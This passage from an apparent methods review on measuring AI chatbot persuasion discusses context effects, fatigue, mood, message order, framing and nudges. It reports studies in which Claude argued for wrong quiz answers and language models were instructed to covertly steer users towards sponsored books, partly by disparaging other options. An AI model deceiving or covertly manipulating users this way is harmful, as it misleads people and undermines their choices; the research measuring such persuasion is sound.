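One comparison in the meta-analysis comes from an experiment in which each participant faced more than one setting. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people answer ten two-choice quiz questions for money. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned a bonus for persuading them. The experiment randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question.

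Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when the persuader argued for the right answer (88.6% against 85.1%) and 10.3 points when the persuader argued for the wrong one (45.7% against 35.4%). A test with only truthful arguments would therefore have missed the larger and more worrying lead.

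Some of that contrast comes from the scale. Humans persuaded 85% of people with truthful arguments, which left Claude little room to do better. Measured as an odds ratio, Claude's advantage was similar for truthful arguments (about 1.4) and deceptive ones (about 1.5). The 10.3 pp figure is still the right one for estimating how many more people an AI would mislead, but the evidence that Claude is especially good at deception is much weaker. Liu and colleagues also found that the AI's persuasiveness depended on the model and faded over repeated questions, while humans' persuasiveness did not fade.

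### The case that context matters little

Some political scientists doubt that context makes much difference. In 2020, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck published *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, which reports 59 randomised experiments with advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign. The effects were small in every context and for every kind of message and viewer they compared. They didn't find support for the common explanation that small average effects hide large ones that cancel out because an advertisement wins over one group and puts off another.

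In his 2022 book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock argues more broadly that when different groups receive the same information, their views shift in the same direction by about the same amount, even if they were far apart to begin with. If he is right, a tester doesn't need a separate experiment for every kind of person, and a convenience sample may give a decent estimate for everyone.

Much of the AI evidence fits this view. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two candidates' supporters in how far a chatbot shifted their vote choice, in either the US or Canada. The effects on petition signing were fairly consistent across the eight petitions. If groups responded very differently, tailoring messages to each group should also make them more persuasive, but personal information added only 0.4 pp in the 19-model study. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing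 theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the question is still open. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, acknowledge the dispute over whether groups respond differently to the same message, but say that most scholars still think targeting works.

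Claims about context also warrant scepticism for statistical reasons. Estimates of how effects differ between groups are noisy, and comparing enough subgroups will turn up some that differ by chance. A single surprising result in one country or age group is therefore more likely to be a fluke than a precisely estimated average is.

Bryan, Tipton and Yeager take nearly the opposite position in their 2021 paper, *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*. They argue that researchers should expect effects to vary and design their studies to measure the variation. In their view, the average effect in a convenience sample should not be taken as the effect on everyone else.

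*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) analyses US campaigns' own advertising experiments. It found that the kinds of advertisement that worked best in one election did not reliably work best in another. Munger similarly argues that findings go out of date.

Much of this disagreement arises because the studies measured different quantities. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck asked whether the size of an effect varies between viewers and circumstances within one campaign, while Hewitt and colleagues, who include Coppock, asked whether the ranking of messages carries over from one election to another. Both can be right, since advertisements can all have small effects while the most effective one changes from election to election.

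The size of the average effect also matters. If an advertisement moves one group by 0.5 pp and another by 1 pp, both effects are small and the difference is hard to detect. The same ratio with a chatbot might mean 5 pp for one group and 10 pp for the other, a difference that matters a great deal to anyone estimating harm. Evidence that small effects vary little between groups therefore doesn't show that large effects also vary little.

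The two sides disagree about what a tester may assume without checking. The evidence seems to support Coppock on differences between people who discuss the same topic, and Bryan, Tipton and Yeager on differences between topics, elections and outcomes. The gap between opposing chatbots was 7.2 points larger in Canada than in the US, with an interval from about 4.5 to 9.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This doesn't refute the idea of parallel movement, because Canadians and Americans heard different arguments about different candidates. But a tester who had run only the American experiment would have badly underestimated the Canadian result.

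### Sampling settings and adding an action

Because nobody can test every topic in every country, a workable rule is to sample the settings where people are likely to use the system or where persuasion would do the most harm, and to measure at least one action in each. For a general-purpose chatbot, those settings might be elections, personal finance and health. Net zero is a poor topic for testing a shopping assistant, even if it worked well in another study.

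Within each domain, it's usually better to test many issues with a few people each than one issue with many. Suppose the true effect varies between issues with a standard deviation $b$ of 4 pp, and final attitude scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 25 points. With $N$ participants, half of them in the control group, and $k$ issues drawn at random, the standard error of the average over all such issues is

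$$\sqrt{\frac{b^2}{k} + \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}}$$

If 4,000 people are all tested on one issue, the 95% interval for the whole domain extends 8.0 pp either side of the estimate. Spreading them over 20 issues reduces this to 2.3 pp. An ordinary analysis of the single issue would give a margin of about 1.5 pp, which is right for that issue but much too narrow for the domain.

A tester who wants a prediction interval also needs more than a few settings. The multiplier in the formula is 2.23 for 12 settings but 12.7 for three, because three results are almost no basis for estimating how much a fourth might differ. Testing in three countries is enough to detect a large difference between them but not to forecast results in the rest of the world, so a country with many expected users needs its own test.

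What the comparison group reads or discusses should be as similar as possible across settings. Otherwise, a difference between topics may only reflect better or worse control material, as may have happened with the cards in health and finance. Neutral conversation is easier to match across topics than one-sided reading material.

Measuring an action as well as an attitude requires more participants. If a quarter of people sign a petition, the standard deviation of signing is about 43 percentage points, so the test needs roughly three times as many people as one using an attitude score with a standard deviation of 25 points to reach the same margin of error in points. Ethics also limits which actions can be tested, because nobody should talk participants into a real financial loss in order to measure it. The actions that Hackenburg and colleagues measured were real but required little of participants,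 and their results don't show whether an AI could persuade someone to refuse a vaccine. Still, making a small payment or signing a petition is closer to such a decision than moving one point on an attitude scale.

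## Allowing for hunger, fatigue, distraction and mood

Even on one topic in one country, the same argument may work differently on someone who has just had breakfast and someone at the end of a long shift. Much of the best-known evidence about such states comes from studies that measured other decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner, rather than persuasion.

The distinction matters because a state can change people's answers without changing how far a message moves them. In these invented results, participants rate a policy from 0 to 100:

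| Participants | Control group | After the chatbot | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Tired, but equally easy to persuade | 42 | 51 | 9 |
| Tired and easier to persuade | 42 | 55 | 13 |

In the second row, tiredness lowers everyone's rating by 8 points, and the chatbot moves tired people as far as rested ones. In the third row, the chatbot moves tired people 4 pp further than rested ones, which is the interaction a tester wants to measure. A tester who recorded only the scores after the conversation would find lower scores among tired people in both rows, and might conclude that they are harder to persuade, even though they are easier to persuade in the third row.

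### Hunger and the parole judges

The most famous study of a temporary state, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), analysed 1,112 parole rulings that eight judges in Israel made over 50 days. The judges heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Two meal breaks split each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, then returned to about 65% after the break.

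Danziger and colleagues thought that mental fatigue explained what people now call the "hungry judge" effect. They proposed that making one decision after another tires judges, who then choose the easier option, which is to refuse. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long. When the researchers analysed the number of cases and the minutes since the last break together, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. That counts slightly against hunger, which should grow with time, although the two measures rise together too closely for the analysis to separate them well. Every break also combined a meal with a rest, and nobody measured the judges' mood or mental resources.

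The conclusion depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, challenged this assumption after re-examining the data, adding 227 decisions from 12 hearing days and interviewing people involved in the hearings. They argued that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they adjusted for whether prisoners had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not report whether the trend remained as steep.

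Glöckner also showed that a judge whose leniency never changed could produce much the same curve. Suppose favourable rulings take eight minutes and refusals four, and five minutes remain before lunch. A judge who avoids starting cases that look too long to finish will hear only cases that end in refusal in that last slot. Glöckner simulated such a judge using the real average times and a random case order, and the share of favourable rulings fell about as steeply as in the real data.

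This simulated judge needs a rough idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the amount of paperwork. Danziger and colleagues say that the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. The artefact disappeared from Glöckner's basic simulation when the judge had no foresight. It came back when he both left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis did, and let each ruling slightly resemble the one before.

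The size of the drop is another reason for doubt. A fall from 65% to 5% equals a difference of 1.96 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), more than twice what psychologists conventionally call a large effect. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* argues that no psychological mechanism could be that strong, so psychologists should stop teaching or citing the finding. There could still be a smaller real effect that an artefact exaggerated.

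Newer data fit that reading. Two of the original researchers contributed to a discussion paper by Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, which covers 804 rulings from the same setting. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60% to about 30% as the judges got further from their last break, which is still a large drop (about 0.7 standard deviations). Whether prisoners had a lawyer did not seem to explain the drop, and 11 other case characteristics were balanced across the order of cases. The researchers also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that the drop came mainly from judges aiming for a certain session length. They list hunger, bad mood and tiredness as possible mechanisms but can't tell which is responsible.

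So a case's place in the queue may well affect parole decisions, though probably by much less than first reported, and hunger is only one of several possible reasons. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, counted 1,415 citations of the study by October 2021 and found that the "hungry judge" was a common argument for using AI in courts, on the grounds that machines don't get hungry. He considers the evidence too weak for that purpose. The study provides almost no evidence about persuasion, including whether hungry people are easier for a chatbot to persuade, because it doesn't compare how judges ruled with and without hearing an argument.

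In a 1965 study, Irving Janis, Donald Kaye and Paul Kirschner gave some students peanuts and Pepsi while they read persuasive messages, and gave others nothing. The students who were eating agreed with the messages more. But the students who got nothing weren't necessarily hungry, so testers can't use the result to predict the effect of hunger. A free snack is pleasant and may create goodwill towards whoever provides it, and either could make someone more agreeable. The result is still a reason to ask whether participants are eating.

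### Fatigue at work and in the laboratory

Decision fatigue is the idea that people's decisions get worse as they make more of them. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) looked for it in 26,501 requests from a bank's business customers to change the terms of their loans. The bank's 30 full-time credit officers handled an average of 46 requests a day and turned down about 60%. For a typical loan, the chance of approval was 36.3% before 11:00 and 4.2 percentage points lower between 13:00 and 14:00. It recovered by mid-afternoon and fell again after 17:00.

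Baer and Schnall estimate that these extra refusals cost the bank about $509,000 in a month, because customers were more likely to repay if the bank had approved their request. An electronic system handed out the cases in sequence, so the officers probably did not save the difficult ones for midday. But the researchers inferred tiredness from the time of day, without knowing when the officers took breaks or what other work they were doing.

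A study of a Swedish medical helpline used a better comparison. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) collected data on 231,076 calls to 174 nurses. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data, so they could not pick whichever pattern looked most like fatigue. In the afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just started. Those finishing had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and about four calls for those who had just started.

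The researchers expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent, to be safe, and to fall back more often on their usual rating for that kind of problem. Neither tendency was clear. The difference in urgency was 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from just below zero to 0.10. When the researchers compared calls before and after a break, both estimates were slightly in the opposite direction to the one they predicted. In each of the four tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as under the fatigue hypothesis.

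This is strong evidence against a large effect in that job, although the four tests used subsets of 2,779 to 9,648 calls. Nobody asked the nurses how tired they felt. They also had software to guide them through each patient's symptoms, which may have protected their judgements from fatigue.

The results of these studies look very different on a common scale. The second and third values below are conversions from the published percentages.

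| Study | Comparison | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Danziger and colleagues | First and last rulings in a session | 1.96 |
| Meier and colleagues | Early and late rulings in a session | 0.7 |
| Baer and Schnall | Before 11:00 and 13:00 to 14:00 | 0.10 |
| Andersson and colleagues | Start and end of a shift, urgency rating | 0.05 |

The outcomes in the table differ too much to support a firm conclusion, but someone who knows only the parole study will greatly overestimate the effect of fatigue. Small effects can still matter. On an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.10 standard deviations is 2.5 points, which is not trivial next to a persuasive effect of 9 pp. None of the figures measures an interaction, meaning how much a person's state changes a persuasive effect, so that change could be larger or smaller.

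Laboratory research on fatigue has mostly concerned ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a resource that runs down with use. In a typical experiment, some people spend a few minutes on a task that requires self-control, and then everyone does a second one. Early studies reported that the first task made people worse at the second, but the effect has mostly not appeared in large replications. Glöckner cites one with 23 laboratories and 2,142 participants, which found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, not clearly distinguishable from zero. A second project, led by Kathleen Vohs with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 participants, found a difference of 0.06.

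Baer and Schnall suggest that a few minutes in a laboratory may be too short to cause depletion, which may need hours of demanding work. This is plausible, and it would explain why a pattern appeared at the bank but not in the laboratories. But the Swedish nurses had worked for more than six hours, so long periods of work don't reliably produce the effect either.

Two sets of experiments link depletion directly to persuasion. In 2007, Christian Wheeler, Pablo Briñol and Anthony Hermann reported that people who had just done a task requiring self-control resisted an unwelcome proposal less, mainly when the arguments for it were weak. They reasoned that finding the flaws in an argument takes effort, and that depleted people put in less. In 2008, Melissa Burkley reported that prior effort made people easier to persuade, and that resisting a message left them with less self-control for the next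 task.

These experiments are the right kind because they measure attitudes after a message, but they rely on the short depletion tasks whose effects the large replications could barely detect. Those replications tested performance on other tasks, so they do not directly refute the persuasion results. Still, a tester should treat the persuasion results as a hypothesis until someone repeats the experiments on a large scale.

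This hypothesis conflicts with the usual reading of the parole and bank studies, where fatigue supposedly makes people refuse requests and stick with the status quo. Both could be true if tired people do whatever takes the least effort. For a judge with a stack of files, that is saying no, while for someone whose chatbot keeps arguing, it may be agreeing. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that the effect measured in rested people is smaller or larger than the effect in tired people.

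### Time of day and lost sleep

Researchers often use the time of day as a stand-in for tiredness because it is easy to record, but this can be badly misleading. In the Swedish data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 08:00, 19.3% at around 18:00 and 21.1% at around midnight. The rise is probably due to different patients calling at different hours, for instance when local clinics have closed, rather than to fatigue. Similarly, if a chatbot in an online persuasion test had a larger effect at midnight than at noon, the reason might be that students and shift workers take surveys at midnight.

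People also differ in when they are most alert. In 2005, Robin Martin and Shelley Marrington tested how people who described themselves as morning or evening types responded to a message with strong arguments, either early in the morning or in the evening. People agreed with it more at the time of day that suited them, apparently because they thought about it more. Averaging the results of everyone tested in the morning could hide this effect, because higher agreement among morning types would offset lower agreement among evening types. Tiredness relative to a person's own daily rhythm seems a better measure than the time of day, though this was a single experiment that used only strong arguments.

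In a 2016 experiment on sleep loss by Steven Frenda and colleagues, 88 people worked on a computer after being warned never to press the Escape key. The experimenters later asked them to sign a false statement that they had pressed it. At the first request, 18% of those who had slept signed, compared with 50% of those who had been awake all night. People can sign under pressure without changing their minds, so the result may be more relevant to an AI that pushes people to click or pay than to one that argues about policy. We can also infer little from it about the common case of someone who slept six hours instead of eight.

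### Distraction and the quality of the argument

Theory gives a clearer prediction for distraction than for any other state, and the standard test of that prediction is a 1976 experiment by Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock. Students listened to a message about tuition fees, with either strong or weak arguments, while keeping track of Xs that flashed on a screen. The researchers varied how distracted the students were by changing how often the Xs appeared. Distraction made the strong message less persuasive and the weak one more persuasive.

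The two-route account predicts this, so there is no general answer to whether distraction makes people easier to persuade.

Because distraction interacts with the quality of the argument, it can also change which of two AI systems is more persuasive. A very simple model shows how. Let $s$ be the share of a person's response that comes from weighing the arguments, $q$ the effect the arguments would have on someone who did nothing else, and $c$ the effect of surface cues such as a confident tone. Then

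$$\text{effect} = s\,q + (1 - s)\,c$$

Suppose a careful chatbot has good arguments and a dull manner ($q = 12$, $c = 4$), while a slick one has poorer arguments but sounds like an expert ($q = 8$, $c = 7$). Among attentive people ($s = 0.9$), the careful chatbot has an effect of 11.2 pp and the slick one 7.9 pp. Among distracted people ($s = 0.2$), the careful chatbot has an effect of 5.6 pp and the slick one 7.2 pp. The careful chatbot's effect minus the slick one's is $7s - 3$ pp, so the slick one is more persuasive when $s$ is below about 0.43.

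Distraction lets the slick chatbot overtake the careful one only because the slick one has better cues. If both chatbots had the same manner, distraction would shrink the gap between them but not reverse it. A tester who wants to know whether a ranking is likely to hold for distracted users should therefore check whether the systems differ in style as well as in substance.

In extreme cases, distraction can reverse the effect. If a chatbot's arguments are so bad that they put attentive people off ($q = -3$, with $c = 4$), its effect is −2.3 pp when people are paying attention and 2.6 pp when they are not. Researchers who tested it only on attentive participants would conclude that it was harmless.

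The 1976 experiment is much better evidence about persuasion than the parole study, because the researchers randomised both the students' state and the strength of the arguments, then measured attitudes. Its main limitation is that the setting was unlike a chatbot conversation. The students listened to a recording that kept playing even if they lost track. Someone using a chatbot can pause or scroll back, and has to type replies, which may limit how distracted they can be. We don't know how large the interaction between distraction and argument strength would be in a conversation.

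### Mood

Experiments suggest that mood affects how much the quality of an argument matters. In 1990, Herbert Bless and colleagues had students recall a happy or sad event from their lives and then listen to a message with strong or weak arguments. Only the strong arguments persuaded the sad students, while the happy students responded about equally to both, as distracted people tend to. One explanation is that people take sadness as a sign that something is wrong and needs careful thought, and happiness as a sign that all is well.

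In 1995, Duane Wegener, Petty and Stephen Smith found an exception for uplifting messages, which happy people scrutinised more than sad people did. They proposed that happy people avoid thinking about things that would spoil their mood and are glad to think about things that will maintain it. The direction of mood's effect therefore depends on the message, so a tester can't apply one correction for mood to every topic. Happy users might scrutinise a chatbot's arguments less than sad users do when the topic is nuclear war, but more when it is longer summer holidays.

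Mood may also matter only when people don't notice where it comes from. In a study published in 1994, Robert Sinclair, Melvin Mark and Gerald Clore approached students on pleasant and unpleasant days. Students were less sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments on pleasant days, but not when the researchers first drew their attention to the weather. Asking people about their mood could therefore remove the effect that testers want to study.

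As with hunger and fatigue, some of the evidence on mood concerns decisions rather than persuasion. Meier and colleagues cite studies in which judges ruled more harshly after their college football team lost and on hot days. Holger Spamann disputes the temperature finding in another paper. Even if both findings are right, they only show that mood can shift a decision.

The experiments on mood and persuasion are better suited to the question, but they used small groups of students and often compared extreme moods. A person who has spent several minutes writing about the saddest event of their life is in a more unusual state than most people who open a chatbot.

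### Why weak results for traits don't settle the matter

None of the AI persuasion experiments described so far randomised whether people were tired, hungry, distracted or in a good mood, so they provide no direct estimate of how these states change a chatbot's effect. The personalisation they tested was based mostly on lasting traits such as age and political views, and it added little.

Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, in which an AI argued against the views of nearly 3,700 US adults on immigration or on what schools should teach. The AI moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points, and having their demographic details didn't make it more persuasive.

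Tailoring to the moment could help even if tailoring to the person doesn't, because the two work differently. Knowing that a woman is 45 and conservative may help a system choose its words, whereas knowing that she is exhausted may help it choose when to send them. Argyle and colleagues kept the core claims the same across their conditions and varied only the presentation. Their result is evidence against the value of repackaging the same claims for different people, but it doesn't show whether reaching the same person at a better time would help.

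Two conditions in their study are relevant to people's states. Both were conversations designed to make people think harder, either by debating with them or by asking reflective questions. Because the model was told to write the strongest case it could, the two-route account predicts that more thinking would increase its effect, but the effect didn't increase. The theory may be wrong about such messages, or survey participants may already have been reading the generic message carefully, which would leave a conversation little to add. In the second case, conversation might have a larger advantage among people who are barely paying attention. Testing this would require an experiment that varies attention.

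Reweighting is also harder for states than for traits. A census records how many people are over 65, but not how many are tired or how many chatbot users watch television while they chat. A tester has to collect that information from users, and more than once, because the answers change during the day.

### What to record

The evidence justifies recording these states, which takes about a minute per participant, but not adjusting a result by a fixed amount for any of them.

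| Record | How | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Let the software log the participant's local time at the start and end | The hour is a poor substitute for tiredness |
| Sleep | Ask how long they slept last night and when they woke up | Four hours may be normal for a night worker who naps |
| Food | Ask when they last ate and whether they are eating now | Hunger and eating may have different effects |
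| Tiredness | Ask for a rating from 0 to 10 | People use the scale differently, so repeated ratings from one person are more informative |
| Other activity | Ask where they are, who is with them and what else they are doing | The answer may change during the conversation |
| Mood | Ask for a rating from 0 to 10 | The question itself may weaken the effect of mood |

Participants should answer these questions before the conversation. A long argument with a chatbot can make someone tired or irritable, and a dull one can lead them to start watching television. If a tester measures tiredness afterwards and compares tired and rested people, the groups will differ partly because of what the chatbot did to them. It is still worth asking at the end whether anything interrupted the conversation, but testers should use the answers only to describe what happened, not to divide people into groups.

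The control group must answer the same questions about hunger, fatigue, distraction and mood, because the tester has to compare the two groups within each state to measure the chatbot's persuasive effect. To check whether the questions alter the result, the software can skip them for a randomly chosen fifth of participants. If the chatbot's effect is about the same with and without the questions, they probably do little harm.

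Careful records can show that an effect differs between tired and rested people, but not that tiredness causes the difference. People who are exhausted at noon may have small children, a second job or an illness, and any of these could affect how they respond to an argument. Testing whether tiredness itself is responsible requires an experiment that randomises people's state or the moment of testing, with many more participants than measuring an average effect requires. Records can still show that almost everyone in a test was rested, fed and alone at a desk, in which case reweighting can't extend the result to people in other states or settings.

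## Controlling the order and framing of what people see

Testers have more control over what participants read, in what order and in what words, than over how tired participants are. Some of these decisions make almost no difference to the result, but others matter a great deal. In one recent experiment, a card that people read before the conversation halved a chatbot's effect.

### Two messages and the time between them

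A person who hears both sides of an issue may end up closer to the side they heard first (a primacy effect) or the side they heard last (a recency effect). Experiments have found both, and in 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed that timing can determine which one occurs.

LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes an experiment that used the transcript of a lawsuit over a faulty vaporizer. The researchers edited it into two blocks, one with all the material supporting the plaintiff and the other with the material for the defence. Participants got the blocks either back to back or a week apart, and gave their opinion either straight away or a week later.

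Miller and Campbell took their explanation from research on memory. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, and they may retain whatever they learned first a little better. This table uses invented strengths to illustrate the explanation, but the last column gives the actual findings.

| Gap between messages | Delay before the question | Strength of first message | Strength of second message | Finding |
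|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 10 | No clear advantage |
| None | One week | 5 | 4 | Primacy |
| One week | None | 5 | 10 | Recency |
| One week | One week | 4 | 4 | No clear advantage |

Timing affects the result even in a test with only one chatbot. Participants have often heard the opposing arguments earlier, perhaps weeks before, and they answer the final questions minutes after the chatbot's last message. A long gap between the two sides, with almost no delay before the questions, favours the side heard last. The chatbot's measured effect may therefore be larger than its effect on someone who hears the other side the same evening.

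Memory is at best part of the explanation for order effects. Smith's *Primacy/Recency Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that later findings were not straightforward and that how much people remember only weakly predicts how far a message persuades them.

The effect of message order also depends on how hard people think. In *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) ran two experiments that varied the order of opposing messages and the topic's relevance to the participants. The first message had more influence when people scrutinised the messages closely, and the second had more when they did not. A likely reason is that careful readers form a firm opinion from the first message and judge the second against it, while inattentive readers have no firm opinion to defend.

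Even that pattern depends on how the arguments are arranged. In a 2001 study by Petty and colleagues, people who enjoy thinking hard showed a primacy effect when the arguments for and against came in separate blocks, but a recency effect when the arguments were not separated this way. A conversation in which the user keeps raising objections has no separate blocks, so the older experiments give little guidance on which side would have the advantage.

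### Earlier questions and later answers

When each participant judges several issues, an earlier issue can change the answer to a later one. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all laypeople. In the first two, people judged two legal cases in random order.

In one pair, a hospital patient with either multiple sclerosis or depression wanted to end his life at the hospital so that others could receive his organs. In the other, shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a crew member after either drawing lots or secretly choosing the apprentice. The table gives average ratings, from 0 to 100, of how acceptable the patient's request was or how reasonable the sailors' defence was.

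| Case | Judged first | Judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with multiple sclerosis | 57.9 | 43.4 |
| Patient with depression | 32.8 | 27.2 |
| Sailors who drew lots | 69.3 | 64.4 |
| Sailors who chose the apprentice | 51.5 | 36.2 |

In each pair, the rating of one case fell by about 15 points when it came second, while the rating of the other showed no clear change. When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 62% of participants granted the request, compared with 39% when it followed the depression case. A researcher who used only one order would have reported either majority support or majority opposition, depending on which case came first.

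No simple correction would have fixed this, because one judgment moved toward the comparison case and the other moved away from it. The multiple sclerosis case seemed more like the less acceptable case before it, while killing the apprentice seemed worse in contrast with the fairer method of drawing lots. Asking participants whether the order affected them wouldn't have helped much either, since 61% of those who judged the sailors thought the first case had not influenced their second answer.

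As with fatigue, if the order lowers ratings equally in the control and chatbot groups, the persuasive effect stays the same. The effect changes only if the order alters how far the chatbot moves people, for instance because they recognize its tactics by the second conversation.

### First place in a list of recommendations

Order also matters on the screen, where companies pay for the top positions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) separated the effect of putting a product first from the effect of arguing for it. Their 2,012 participants, all regular ebook readers in the US, each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

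Some people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five language models, which showed books in a row that users could swipe through, also with the sponsored ones first. In one of the language model groups, the model described every book neutrally. In three others, it was instructed to steer people towards the sponsored books.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book (%) | 95% interval | Detection score (%) |
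|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4 | 18.3 to 26.5 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8 | 22.5 to 31.2 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot argues for sponsored books | 61.2 | 56.4 to 65.9 | 17.9 |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 50.6 to 60.4 | 35.1 |
| Same, with instructions to hide the steering | 40.7 | 35.9 to 45.5 | 9.5 |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

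Placement alone had little effect. On the search page, it added 2.4 percentage points to the 20% expected by chance, which could easily be noise. With the chatbot, it added 6.8 points, which is probably a real effect, though not clearly larger than the one on the search page. Telling the model to argue for the same books in the same positions added another 34.4 points. Comparing only the search page with the persuasive chatbot would not have shown how much of the increase came from the conversation itself and how much from the arguments.

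Position may matter more when people have more options and weaker preferences. The chatbot retrieved only five books at a time, few enough for people to look at them all, and regular readers have their own tastes. Someone choosing between fifty nearly identical phone chargers might take the first.

The models persuaded people partly through how they described the books that weren't sponsored. They gave caveats about these books far more often than about sponsored ones, and often described them in a flat sentence. People were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the model did more of this. But the models chose their own tactics, and different customers may have prompted different tactics, which may explain part of the link.

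### The same facts in different words

In a famous 1981 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that wording alone can change a decision. They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Half the students read the outcomes described as lives saved, and half read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Certain option | Risky option | Chose the certain option |
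|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving none | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 dead | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die | 22% |

The options are the same in both rows, yet the share choosing the certain one differs by 50 points. A 2014 project that repeated the experiment in dozens of laboratories confirmed the effect but found it about half as large on a standardised scale.

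Psychologists still argue about why it happens. David Mandel reported in 2014 that most people read "200" as "at least 200", and that the effect vanished when the text made clear that the numbers were exact. If he is right, the two wordings give readers slightly different facts. A tester who rewrites a question can also change the facts it conveys while assuming that only the style has changed.

Political framing usually changes which side of an issue is emphasised, for example by presenting a rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. *Real, but Limited*, Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner's 2022 meta-analysis of 138 experiments, found that framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but almost none on behaviour. The effects were small when people met competing frames. A chatbot that talks to someone for several minutes with no opponent is working under the conditions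 in which framing looks strongest.

Researchers have often compared appeals to gains ("if you use sunscreen, your skin will stay healthy") with appeals to losses ("if you don't, you may get skin cancer") in advice on health and similar topics. In 2006, Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen pooled 165 such comparisons with about 50,000 participants. The average correlation between the type of appeal and persuasion was 0.02, equivalent to a difference of about one point between the two appeals on an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25.

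O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken generalised this result in 2021, in a paper whose title begins *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*. They examined 30 meta-analyses, each about one choice that a writer can make, such as whether to mention opposing arguments. Their case has three steps:

1. The average difference between the two versions of a message is usually small.
2. The difference varies so much between studies that the prediction interval often includes advantages for either version, so a writer can't count on the version that is better on average.
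3. Specifying the conditions under which one version should win, such as a certain kind of topic or audience, usually leaves the interval almost as wide.

The argument concerns only the difference in effect between two versions of a message. A chatbot could still move people by 9 percentage points with either version. Instructions to an AI can still matter, because they can change what information it gives as well as how it presents it. Lin and colleagues' chatbots, for instance, were much less persuasive without facts and evidence.

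If O'Keefe and Hoeken are right, though, a tester who tries one wording of a message learns about that wording but little about the strategy behind it. An experiment needs several gain appeals and several loss appeals to show which type works better, however many people take part.

### The dispute over nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or changing its cost much. Putting a product first in a list and ticking a box in advance are both nudges. Researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general.

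In a 2022 meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues estimated the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations, which would be nearly 11 points on an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied that the estimate mostly reflected publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish striking results and leave out the rest. After correcting for this bias, they estimated the average at 0.04, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

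Publication bias can produce a gap that large without anyone falsifying data. In a study with 50 people in each group, the estimated effect has to be at least about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals published only significant results, every published estimate from such studies would be at least that big, even if the nudges did nothing.

The estimated average effect depends heavily on the amount of publication bias, which is unknown because nobody can count the unpublished studies. Mertens and colleagues had calculated that moderate bias would reduce their estimate to about 0.3 and severe bias to below 0.1. Maier and colleagues agreed that results varied between nudges, so some may work well even if the average is near zero.

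A comparison that avoids most publication bias supports a small positive effect. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the results of 126 published and unpublished trials by two American "nudge units", teams that run such experiments for governments. Those nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in trials published in academic journals.

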